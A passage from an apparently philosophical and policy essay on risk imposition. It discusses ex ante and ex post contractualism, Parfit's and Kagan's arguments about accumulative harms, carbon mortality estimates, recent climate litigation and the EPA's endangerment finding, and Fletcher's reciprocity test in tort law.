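Perhaps the names of the people who will be harmed should not affect the choice if they do not affect what will happen. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, develop this idea into an argument against the ex ante Pareto principle.

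In one thought experiment, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same medicine. The equal medicine would leave both boys with considerably impaired sight. The risky medicine would give one boy excellent sight and the other a severe impairment, and each boy has an equal chance of either outcome. Excellent sight is worth 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65. The risky medicine therefore has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, compared with 0.8 for the equal medicine, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

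Their argument for the equal medicine runs as follows:

1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would leave Bill severely impaired, she ought to choose the equal medicine.
2. If she knew that it would leave Adam severely impaired, she also ought to choose the equal medicine.
3. Teresa knows that it will leave one of them severely impaired.
4. She therefore knows that she would rightly choose the equal medicine if she had full information, whatever the information turned out to be.
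5. If someone knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them that way now.
6. Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine.

The fifth step, the *Principle of Full Information*, is hard to reject in simple cases. A walker who would wear boots if she knew it would rain, and also if she knew it would snow, should wear boots when she knows only that it will do one or the other.

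The first two steps are moral assumptions. A utilitarian would reject them because the risky medicine gives the boys a total well-being of 1.65 and the equal medicine only 1.6. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa is an egalitarian, who would give up a little of that total to help whoever ends up worse off.

Teresa might tell the boy who did badly that a guardian who cared only about him, and knew what she knew, would have chosen the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardian would have approved only out of ignorance. If Teresa could find out for free which boy would lose, she would have to, and it would be no excuse that neither she nor the guardian had checked. Even when she can't find out, she can infer that one of the boys' two guardians would object if fully informed.

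An equal chance may also matter because it is fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this by making the chance part of the outcome. It may be less unfair for Bill to see badly if he had an even chance of excellent sight than if he never had that chance. Teresa would then have to decide whether this fairness makes up for the boys' unequal sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave this open, because the Principle of Full Information is compatible with either answer.

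The principle applies to the genotype vaccine with the lost names, because exactly 1,000 children will die whoever they are. If the government would choose the leg vaccine once it had the names, it should choose it without them. But the principle does not strictly apply to the lottery vaccine, because in one possible, though absurdly improbable, state of the world that vaccine saves everyone and is clearly better. Using the argument against the lottery vaccine would require a version of the principle that ignores very improbable states, which is a kind of de minimis rule.

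Teresa's egalitarianism might not favour the leg vaccine anyway. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not claim that every gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to everybody else. On Rüger's figures, each of a million children loses 2 units of well-being with the leg vaccine, 2 million in total, whereas the expected loss with the lottery vaccine is about 10,000 units. A moderate egalitarian could accept the deaths from the lottery vaccine even with full information.

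Their real example is a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms, including harms from follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise end up among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that a doctor acting for one patient should not recommend a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. But they think public officials also have a duty of distributive justice. Officials might rightly take money from services that help every woman a little and use it to make screening less harmful, even if this slightly worsened each woman's prospects.

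### Horton's criticism and the glass boxes

In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton rejects both versions of the complaint model, arguing that minimizing the strongest complaint has implausible results in cases of risk whether one judges complaints by people's prospects or by what happens to them. Rüger's objection to the ex ante version involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra heavy glass. You must tell him either to fire at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the heavy ones, which will deflect the bullets but shatter enough to disfigure everyone in them permanently. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everybody. Full health is worth 10, life with the disfigurement 9.5, and death 0.

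If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both versions of contractualism require you to save her, because nobody else would lose more than half a unit. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which.

| Target | Each hostage's risk | Expected well-being of each hostage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary box | 1 in 26 of death | 9.62 | 10 |
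| The 25 heavy boxes | 25 in 26 of disfigurement | 9.52 | 12.5 |

The ex ante view now requires you to have the person in the ordinary box killed to save 25 people from a relatively minor injury. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this very hard to accept, because they rejected utilitarianism partly to avoid such sacrifices.

When everyone has the same chances, each person's expected loss is the total expected loss divided by the number of people, so whatever minimizes one also minimizes the other. The ex ante view would spare the person in the ordinary box if there were fewer than 20 heavy boxes and sacrifice her if there were more, although nobody's injury would be any worse. In cases like this one, at least, Fried seems right that the principle is aggregation under a different name.

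Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". He can point out that all 26 hostages would want the villain to fire at the ordinary box, since that gives each of them the best prospects. A utilitarian total does not supply this reason by itself. But one hostage would agree only because she did not know which box she was in.

### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) keeps the ex ante view but separates ignorance from chance. He borrows several cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which the government must stop a catastrophe and can choose only who suffers the side effects. In one, a Florida man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg unless the government chooses the other option, which spreads dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a genetic susceptibility that nobody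 can trace.

Given what anyone knows, each Californian's risk is one in 40 million, and Bob has by far the strongest complaint. But the person with the susceptibility already exists, and the dust is certain to kill her. Steuwer counts her complaint at full strength even though nobody knows who she is, so on this view Bob must lose his leg.

Otsuka's next case replaces the dust with a giant roulette wheel that will drop a ball on one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so nothing determines beforehand who will die. Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer would let the wheel spin, because when the government decides, every Californian really does have only a one in 40 million chance of dying. He calls the victim of the dust *doomed* and the victim of the wheel *luckless*.

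This answers the objection about the glass boxes. The person in the ordinary box is doomed whether or not the boxes are opaque, so you should save her in both cases. The children who would die from the genotype vaccine are also doomed with or without a list of their names, so on this view restoring a database does not change what the government may do.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War that Anatol Rapoport, who first told it, could not vouch for. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, only one pilot in four survived his missions. Planes carrying more bombs and less fuel could have done the same work with half as many pilots, but those pilots would have had no way to return. Steuwer thinks the base was right to reject this plan, because it would have doomed particular men. But among 100 pilots, the plan would have killed 50 instead of 75, and it is far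 from obvious that avoiding doomed victims justifies 25 more deaths.

It is also hard to tell who is doomed. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million. According to Steuwer, it matters morally whether the deaths result from random mutations or from genes the victims already have, but he admits that officials often cannot be certain which. Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist. If they do not, and making toast kills a neighbour, the neighbour was doomed before anyone switched on the toaster.

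### The trapped miner

The ex ante view can also favour one known person over a larger number of unknown ones. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or spend the money on safety. The safety work would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners, which should save two lives. Each of them would gain only 2 percentage points of safety, so none has a complaint as strong as the trapped miner's, and Frick would rescue him.

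Many people would agree. Rüger adds that the ex post view might lead to the same conclusion, because the chance that the safety work would save at least two lives is only about 60 percent. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the company could expect the work to save 20 lives, and the trapped man would still have the strongest ex ante complaint. Frick thinks his theory "goes too far" at some such number, and he would then let the much greater loss of life override it.

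Rüger objects that a theory needing this much help from total well-being may not be worth keeping. An ex post contractualist could make the same exception for the lottery vaccine, since a million paralysed legs are a large loss too. John's milder conclusion, in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), is that ex ante contractualism fits common judgements in many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but perhaps not in all. He still thinks a complete ethics of risk should take account of the considerations that ex ante contractualism identifies.

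### When somebody will probably die

The ex post view has more difficulty permitting everyday activities. In the city of a million people, at least one person dies from the ten daily acts in about 97 percent of years. If that person's complaint counts at full strength, it outweighs anyone's complaint about going without toast, and the paralysis problem returns.

An ex post contractualist could discount the complaint of whoever would die by the chance that anyone dies. Steuwer shows that whether the act is permissible then depends on the size of the population. In his example, polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that has a separate one in 40 million chance of killing each person. Across the state, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the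 chance is about 1.1 percent. A death discounted to 1.1 percent might be a weaker complaint than a lost finger, in which case the county may release the chemical. Every county of that size or smaller may then do the same, but the state government may not do it for them all, even though each resident would face the same risk.

The example of the thousand towns and their pesticide raised the same difficulty, but here it is harder to dismiss as a defect of thresholds. Contractualism requires officials to justify the chemical to each person, and no one seems to have a complaint against the state that she would not also have against her county.

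*Risks and Weak Aggregation* suggests that the perspective policy-makers should use depends on what they are doing. An official who only affirms that people may make certain choices for themselves need not adopt a new social view of the risk. One who regulates a problem that emerges from many choices should treat the regulation as her own act and use whichever model suits it. A government that leaves toasters alone seems to be only affirming people's choices, while one that releases a chemical into the water is itself imposing the risk. This would explain why people judge the two cases differently, but a regulator would still have to decide when 3.65 deaths a year count as an emergent problem.

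Discounting also makes the ex post view sensitive to how deaths cluster. Steuwer compares three ways of saving Bob's leg, each of which puts all 40 million Californians at risk.

| Source of risk | Each Californian's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roulette wheel that picks one victim | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100 percent |
| A separate gun aimed at each person, firing at random | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63 percent |
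| A gas that will either do nothing or kill everyone | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

If the strength of the worst-off Californian's complaint depends on the chance that anybody dies, the complaint against spinning the wheel is overwhelming and the complaint against releasing the gas is trivial. The ex post view would then favor releasing the gas to save Bob's leg, but not spinning the wheel. To avoid this, defenders of the view could add up the 40 million trivial complaints about the gas. Steuwer asks why they could not then also add up the football viewers' complaints and leave the technician to suffer his electric shocks.

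One answer is that even a tiny risk of death is a more serious kind of complaint than annoyance, so only risks of death can add up to outweigh the loss of a leg. Steuwer replies that supporters of the ex ante view could give the same answer, which would remove much of the reason to prefer the ex post view.

Some philosophers accept this sort of *partial aggregation*, in which many fairly serious harms can outweigh a death but no number of trivial ones can. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, considers how to extend it to risk. He concludes that, contrary to the most popular ex ante and ex post views, we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than save a few people from certain harm of the same kind. A regulator who used expected harm would easily reach the same conclusion, because she would treat the wheel, the guns and the gas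 alike, but she would also have to explain why no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

### Headaches and five million drivers

The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks that she may. He argues that relieving enough people of headaches can be more important than preventing one death. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, set out the three judgements on which his argument turns:

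1. One premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them.
2. If a poisonous gas gives each of five million people in a city a one in a million chance of dying, that is worse than one premature death.
3. Five million headaches are worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying. If that were the risk of driving to the shop for headache tablets, few people would tell them all to stay at home.

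Each judgement seems reasonable, but together they form a circle. The death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than the death. We must reject at least one judgement, and Norcross rejects the first.

The arithmetic supports his case. Five million risks of one in a million amount to five expected deaths, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 percent. At $6 million per death, each driver's risk costs $6, so a driver who sensibly makes the trip must value the relief at more than $6. The relief is then worth more than $30 million to all the drivers together, which exceeds the cost of the five expected deaths.

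Contractualists can break the circle by rejecting a different judgement. On the ex ante view, a known person who is certain to die has a far stronger complaint than anyone exposed to the gas, so the second judgement is false. On the ex post view, one of the drivers will almost certainly die, and her complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about a headache, so the third is false. Both views have implications that are hard to accept. On the ex ante view, we should release the gas to save one known person, although five others would probably die. On the ex post view, there is an objection to a trip that every driver has good reason to make.

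Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle. They think people judge the gas and the driving differently because they give the same probability different weights. In general, if a policy gives person *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of suffering one unit of harm, its weighted expected harm is

*w*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + *w*(*p*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *w*(*p<sub>n</sub>*)

where *w* is a function that describes how heavily people weight each probability. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, the sum is ordinary expected harm, and both stories come to five deaths. But people drive every day without dying, so they may treat one in a million as zero, which reduces the drivers' total to nothing. The gas is new and frightening, and if people treat its one in a million as ten in a million, the total rises to 50 deaths.

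Some evidence supports this pattern. People tend to underweight rare events they know from experience and overweight those they have only read about, although a recent disaster can reverse this. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this caused a significant increase in deaths.

The explanation is psychologically plausible, and it may also help explain why toasters worry so few people. But it does not solve Norcross's problem. If the risk is really one in a million, about five of the drivers will die, however little they think about it. Familiarity is not a good reason for a regulator to weight the same probability differently in the two cases. Once she uses the same weight for both, the three judgements conflict again. She could reasonably treat the cases differently because the drivers chose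 their risk for their own benefit and the city's residents did not, but this difference in consent would not justify weighting the probabilities differently.

Beckers and colleagues also propose adding a fixed penalty when a policy concentrates harm on an identifiable group, which could be a single person. This could make one death worse than five million headaches. But if every headache adds the same small amount of harm, some larger number of headaches would outweigh the death plus the penalty, as Norcross claims.

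## Harms made of many people's small contributions

Thousands of drivers each add a little exhaust to a city's air, and the combined smog makes people ill, although no single car emits enough to do so. This differs from a government releasing a gas, which is one act with millions of possible victims.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called this kind of harm *accumulative*. Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* defines it as harm that many people's actions bring about but no single person's action is sufficient to cause.

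Accumulative harms pose a problem for a government that may forbid only what harms others. It has no grounds for stopping any one driver, because that driver's exhaust would be harmless alone, and stopping them all would end driving. Feinberg proposed that the legislature decide how much pollution to allow in total and divide that amount among the people who want to pollute, so that a polluter does wrong by exceeding her share.

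Suppose the air in a valley stays healthy up to 1,000 kilograms of soot a day, and 2,000 households each want to run a stove that emits one kilogram a day. The regulator could let every household run its stove for half the day, or she could license only the 1,000 households that have no other heating. She might also let households trade their allowances. She can use chemistry to find the safe total, but not to decide how to divide it. A household with no other heating that runs its stove all day would break the rule under the first scheme but not the second, although it emits the same amount of soot.

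Kernohan concludes that rights cannot justify protecting people from pollution made up of many people's small contributions, and that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. McCarthy could disagree if one car's exhaust carries even a minute risk, since under the Risk Thesis each driver would infringe the rights of everyone who breathes it. So it matters whether a contribution that seems to make no difference imposes any risk.

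### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described five mistakes people make in "moral mathematics", including ignoring small chances and ignoring small effects.

Parfit's example of a small chance is a nuclear reactor with many components, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If there were 100 reactors with 100 such components each, engineers who ignored this chance could expect a catastrophe about every hundred days. Parfit held that nobody should ignore a small chance when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times, as they do when making toast.

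For small effects, he imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the dial on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. Each victim's dial still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

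Parfit thought the torturers were clearly still acting wrongly, and he offered more than one explanation. A victim's pain might worsen by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms. Or each torturer might act wrongly because of what they all do together, even if he himself harms nobody.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but she finds Parfit's main arguments for this "highly questionable". Parfit himself withdrew one of his explanations. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that he had been wrong to accuse others of ignoring the effects of what people do together, because "we never need to appeal to these effects". If so, the explanation of why a person's act is wrong must lie in that act itself.

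### Kagan's chickens

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to give such an explanation for every harm of this kind. He writes as a consequentialist, for whom an act is objectionable only if things would have gone better without it. His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. He assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than the customer enjoys eating it, but the chicken on the shelf is already dead, and the butcher will hardly notice one sale. The argument runs as follows:

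1. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and he orders another crate for every 25 he sells.
2. The customer does not know how many chickens other people will buy that day.
3. As far as she knows, there is a 1 in 25 chance that her purchase will bring the day's total to an exact multiple of 25.
4. If it does, the farm will raise and slaughter 25 more chickens because of her.
5. Her purchase therefore has an expected harm of 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering.

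The number 25 does not matter. If one act in *n* triggers a harm of size *n*, and the others do nothing, then

Expected harm of one act = (1/*n*) × *n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 0 = 1

If every thousandth barbecue in a city made the smoke thick enough to put a thousand people in hospital, each barbecue would have an expected harm of one hospital stay, even though 999 in 1,000 would hurt nobody.

Kagan points out that it is a mistake to blame the customer who buys the 25th chicken. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If the total is exactly 25, any of the 25 customers could have prevented the order by staying away. If the total is 67, no single customer could have changed the order, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales.

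The argument depends on the buyer not knowing how many other people will buy chickens. Kagan imagines a customer who receives proof that exactly 66 others will buy them that day. Her purchase then has no expected harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from effects such as encouraging others. If she had learned that 74 others would buy chickens, she would know that her purchase would cause 25 more to be killed.

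In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that real customers often know enough to be in the first position. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more only if he sold over 18,000. At 15,000 sales, he prints 1.33 shirts for every shirt he sells, but one more sale has practically no chance of making him print more. The average effect of a purchase is therefore a poor guide to its expected effect. Budolfson thinks meat suppliers have similar buffers, such as selling surplus meat for dog food.

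Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If orders change less often, they may also change by more. To conclude that a purchase is harmless, a customer would have to know roughly where the threshold is and how many other people will buy. Richard's customers know this, but supermarket customers usually don't. Hedden adds that low profits one year can discourage farmers from investing the next, so a sale that changes nothing this month may still have a small chance of a large effect later.

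Budolfson's objection is convincing for a small business with steady sales. It is weaker for air pollution that is already making people ill, because the city has passed some of the thresholds and further ones may be at any higher level of pollution. Hedden also observes that the expected effect of a person's contribution usually shrinks as they learn more, except in the rare case where they turn out to be at a threshold. With better information, most contributors would therefore be excused, and a few would have a very strong reason to stop.

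### Harms that seem to have no trigger

Pain doesn't increase in large steps, the way a shop's orders increase by the crate. Kagan adapts Parfit's case to a single victim whose machine has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Nobody, including the victim, can tell the difference between 777 switches and 778. If one more switch never makes the pain worse, then flipping a switch doesn't carry even a small chance of a large harm, so the formula has nothing to multiply.

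Kagan replies that this case is impossible. With no switches on, the victim would say he is not in pain. If each added switch felt exactly the same as the one before, he would have to give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand, when he is in agony. At least one switch must therefore make a difference to how he feels. The difference could be slight, such as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

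Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued in 2011 that Kagan had not established his conclusion. The victim's answer has to change somewhere, but because "in pain" is vague, like "bald", he might change his answer at a point where nothing about the pain has changed.

Arithmetic shows what Nefsky would have to deny. Let *P*<sub>k</sub> be the amount of pain with *k* switches on. Then

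(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) + (*P*<sub>2</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>) + … + (*P*<sub>1000</sub> − *P*<sub>999</sub>) = *P*<sub>1000</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>

Together, the switches make the difference between no pain and agony, so they cannot all add zero pain. A person who has no idea how many other switches are on should expect hers to add a thousandth of the total. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that there is an exact amount of pain at each setting, and that denial is not absurd.

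Most of the replies to Nefsky try not to rely on exact amounts. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that cases like this are always misdescribed. In his view, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and the expected harm is much the same either way. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious flaws, but thinks she has not shown that Kagan's conclusion is false. He argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold. On one of them, the *epistemic view*, a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know.

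Hedden uses a weaker assumption. If one setting is exactly as bad as the next, and the next is exactly as bad as the one after it, then the first is exactly as bad as the third. A thousand switches are not exactly as bad as none, so somewhere two neighbouring settings are not equally bad. But he concedes that neither has to be worse, because they could be *on a par*, as two very different careers might be when neither is better and a small pay rise in one would not make it better than the other. Hedden therefore accepts that some accumulative harms have no trigger. He thinks consequentialists can still usually condemn contributing to these harms, using a theory of how to choose between options that are on a par.

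Nefsky does not want to excuse the torturers. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand men dying of thirst in a desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, no more than a drop. She thinks each person has a reason to pour in her pint, and that the reason must be that the pint could help.

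Some philosophers say instead that a person should contribute in order to take part in a good project. Nefsky replies that if the pint were useless, pouring it in would not be doing one's part. If taking part only meant expressing concern, holding up a banner would do just as well, even though it would leave the men thirsty. She proposes that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference between one result and another. This fits how people usually talk about helping, but it doesn't provide a value for each pint, which a regulator would need to compare with the cost of the water.

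The dispute matters less to a regulator who controls all thousand switches, because she knows that together they cause agony and she can cap the number, whatever one switch does. It matters much more to a regulator who may intervene only against harmful acts, one at a time. If Kagan is right, she can treat each contribution as an ordinary small risk. If some harms have no trigger, she might find no harmful act to stop, even though the victim is in agony.

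### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Among accumulative harms, researchers have tried hardest to measure one person's contribution to climate change. The Grantham Centre's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* explains that the philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people. He divided the total harm in proportion to emissions. If the average American is responsible for one two-billionth of total emissions, and those emissions seriously harm two billion people over the next thousand years, her share is one person, or two if they harm four billion.

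Both the number of victims and the thousand-year period are very uncertain, and Nolt's total combines suffering with death. Dividing a harm into equal shares is also questionable. Kagan, following Parfit, imagines five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Dividing the credit equally gives each of them five lives, although the other four would still have saved all 25 if any one of them had gone elsewhere.

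Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, instead estimated how many deaths one additional tonne would cause. He added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and calculated the effect of a tonne emitted in 2020 on each year until 2100:

Deaths per tonne = Σ (proportional rise in the death rate per extra degree) × (extra degrees caused by the tonne) × (deaths expected that year without climate change)

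If the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100, the model's central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne emitted in 2020, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. That is as much as 3.5 average Americans or 146 average Nigerians emit in their lifetimes. In the model, deaths rise steeply above 2 °C, from about 100,000 a year to over four million at 4 °C, so most of the harm from a tonne emitted in 2020 comes late in the century. A million extra tonnes would kill five people between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

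If the world instead limits warming to 2.4 °C, the expected death toll falls by about half, to one death per 9,318 tonnes. The expected harm from one person's emissions therefore depends heavily on what everybody else does, as with the butcher's crates.

In *How much harm does each of us do?*, John Broome (2021) measures the harm in years of life lost, so the death of a frail ninety-year-old counts for less than the death of a child. He calls his estimate very tentative.

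| Estimate | Assumption about the world | Harm from an average American's lifetime emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt | Emissions seriously harm two to four billion people over 1,000 years | One or two people suffer or die |
| Bressler | 4.1 °C of warming by 2100 | 0.29 deaths |
| Bressler | 2.4 °C of warming by 2100 | 0.14 deaths |
| Broome | Very weak response to climate change | Six or seven years of life |
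| Broome | Moderately strong response | About half a year of life |

Bressler and Broome roughly agree about the worse future. If each victim loses about 20 years of life, Bressler's 0.29 deaths amount to nearly six years. They disagree more about the better future, where Bressler's figure converts to almost three years, though their scenarios may not match.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Bressler's low estimate for the hotter scenario is minus 0.000171 deaths per tonne, which would mean that emissions save lives, presumably because fewer people die in milder winters. His high estimate is three times the central one. He reviewed 100 studies and found only three that came close enough to his criteria to use. The model also leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and flooding, as well as every death after 2100, so Bressler thinks the central figure is more likely too low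 than too high.

Even so, the estimate can be compared with everyday risks. By Bressler's figures, an average American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, enough to cause roughly one expected death per thousand years of driving. A day's driving therefore carries an expected harm of about three millionths of a death, a figure nearly 3,000 times the risk of fire that Smith attributes to making a round of toast.

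Making toast also causes carbon dioxide emissions. A 1,000-watt toaster that runs for two and a half minutes uses about 0.04 kilowatt-hours, and generating that much electricity in the United States releases roughly 15 grams of the gas. At Bressler's central figure, this is about 3.4 billionths of a death. The emissions may therefore pose a greater risk than a toaster fire does, although nobody would ever trace a death to one person's toast.

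On the ex ante contractualist view, a tiny share of responsibility for a vast number of deaths is not the same as responsibility for one death, because each future victim has only a minute complaint against any one American. A regulator who uses expected harm has no such reason to discount the tiny share, because the deaths are just as real when many people cause them.

### Too small to matter in law

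Governments make the same excuse as the factory owner and the torturer. Switzerland produces about a thousandth of the world's greenhouse gases, so even if it stopped entirely, the climate would hardly change. Four older women and an association of older women sued the country anyway for doing too little about climate change.

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument. The Court required only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not proof that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. This is closer to Kagan's test than to asking whether one country's emissions are sufficient to hurt anyone. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*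 (2024), the right to private and family life includes a right to effective protection by the state from serious effects of climate change.

The Court allowed the association to bring the case on behalf of many people at risk, and the association won. The Court ruled the four women's own complaints inadmissible because none of them met its especially high threshold for counting as a victim.

Cordelia Bähr, the applicants' lawyer, argues in *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* (2025) that Switzerland must now calculate its fair share of the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit, and pass laws to stay within it. This is Feinberg's method applied to countries. The total follows from the 1.5 °C target, but science does not determine what share is fair, as with the stoves in the valley. According to the website of the KlimaSeniorinnen association, the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how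 countries carry out the Court's judgments, sent the Swiss government "back to the drawing board" in March 2025.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles contribute to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* was the basis for the agency's limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in August 2025 and did so on 12 February 2026, in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The final rule, published six days later, also repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for new cars and trucks, according to DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

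The EPA's main reason was legal. According to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, the agency now reads the Clean Air Act as giving it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. The EPA also argued that vehicles' contribution was too small. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* quotes the rule as finding that even eliminating greenhouse gases from vehicles would have no more than a "de minimis impact" on global temperature and sea level. The EPA used these two measures as proxies for harm to health and welfare, and called keeping the standards unreasonable because of their "futility" and burdens.

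Temperature is a poor proxy for harm because it does not show how many people a small change affects. Suppose 250 million American vehicles each emit as much as Bressler's average car. Together they would produce about 1.16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At the usual scientific estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, one year's emissions would warm the world by about 0.0005 °C. At Bressler's central figures, they would also cause about 260,000 deaths by 2100 in the hotter scenario and 124,000 in the cooler one.

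The EPA could answer that these figures are too uncertain to rely on, and Bressler's range partly supports this. But uncertainty about the number of deaths doesn't show that the number is trivial. The EPA could also point out that standards for new vehicles remove only part of the fleet's emissions, at considerable cost. That is a reason to compare the cost with the deaths prevented, whereas a finding of futility lets the agency skip that comparison.

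The argument from size also has the defect that Lundgren and Stefánsson found in the case of the thousand towns. If half a thousandth of a degree of warming is too little to regulate, every country could divide its emissions into sectors that each cause no more than that, and dismiss them one at a time. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, as much as some 35 sectors the size of the American fleet. Each sector would have a de minimis effect on the temperature, and together they would warm the planet by nearly a fifth of a degree every decade.

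## Mutual exchange of risk

A driver might defend the risk she imposes on strangers by pointing out that they drive too, and that she puts up with a similar risk from them. The same defence seems to apply to making toast, since a neighbour who might die in a toaster fire probably owns a toaster. If people may impose small risks because they accept similar ones in return, a regulator could set the de minimis threshold at the level of risk people already exchange instead of choosing a number arbitrarily.

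### Fletcher's test for accidents

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that people have a right to compensation for injuries from *nonreciprocal* risks, meaning risks greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. Two planes flying near each other create roughly equal risks of a collision, so neither pilot owes the other anything if they collide and neither was careless. People on the ground pose no danger to planes, so a pilot who crashes into a house must pay for the damage even if he flew carefully.

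Fletcher contrasts this with a theory that compares total harms and benefits. Under that theory, the householder gets no compensation if flying does more good than harm overall. Both theories excuse a careful motorist who hits another motorist, Fletcher's because the two drivers endangered each other equally, and the rival theory because driving does more good than harm.

George Fletcher's main example is the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*. A landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the landowner pay, although only his contractors had been negligent. Fletcher thinks the decisive point was that the mine owner had imposed no comparable risk on the landowner. He thinks the landowner would have owed nothing if he had built the reservoir in textile country, among other people's dams and reservoirs. Similarly,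 most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and these risks offset each other, but someone who brings an unruly horse into the city imposes more risk than everyone else does.

Where risks match, making everyone pay for accidents would only replace the risk of injury with the risk of liability. In the city of a million, a resident would pay about $22 a year to insure the ten small risks she imposes each day, and would receive protection worth about $22 from everybody else's insurance. This makes McCarthy's duty to compensate somewhat less burdensome, because most of the payments would cancel out.

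Whether risks match depends on whom one compares. Fletcher compares pet owners with the whole community but drivers only with other people who drive normally, and he allows that negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. Equal risks can also be large. He derives his test from a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". Read literally, that right would rule out driving, since everyone would be safer from crashes if nobody drove. Fletcher avoids this result because he thinks a violation entitles the victim to compensation, but not to have the activity stopped. His test is therefore useful to a court after a crash, but much less useful to a regulator who has to decide beforehand which acts to prevent.

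### Hansson's fair system

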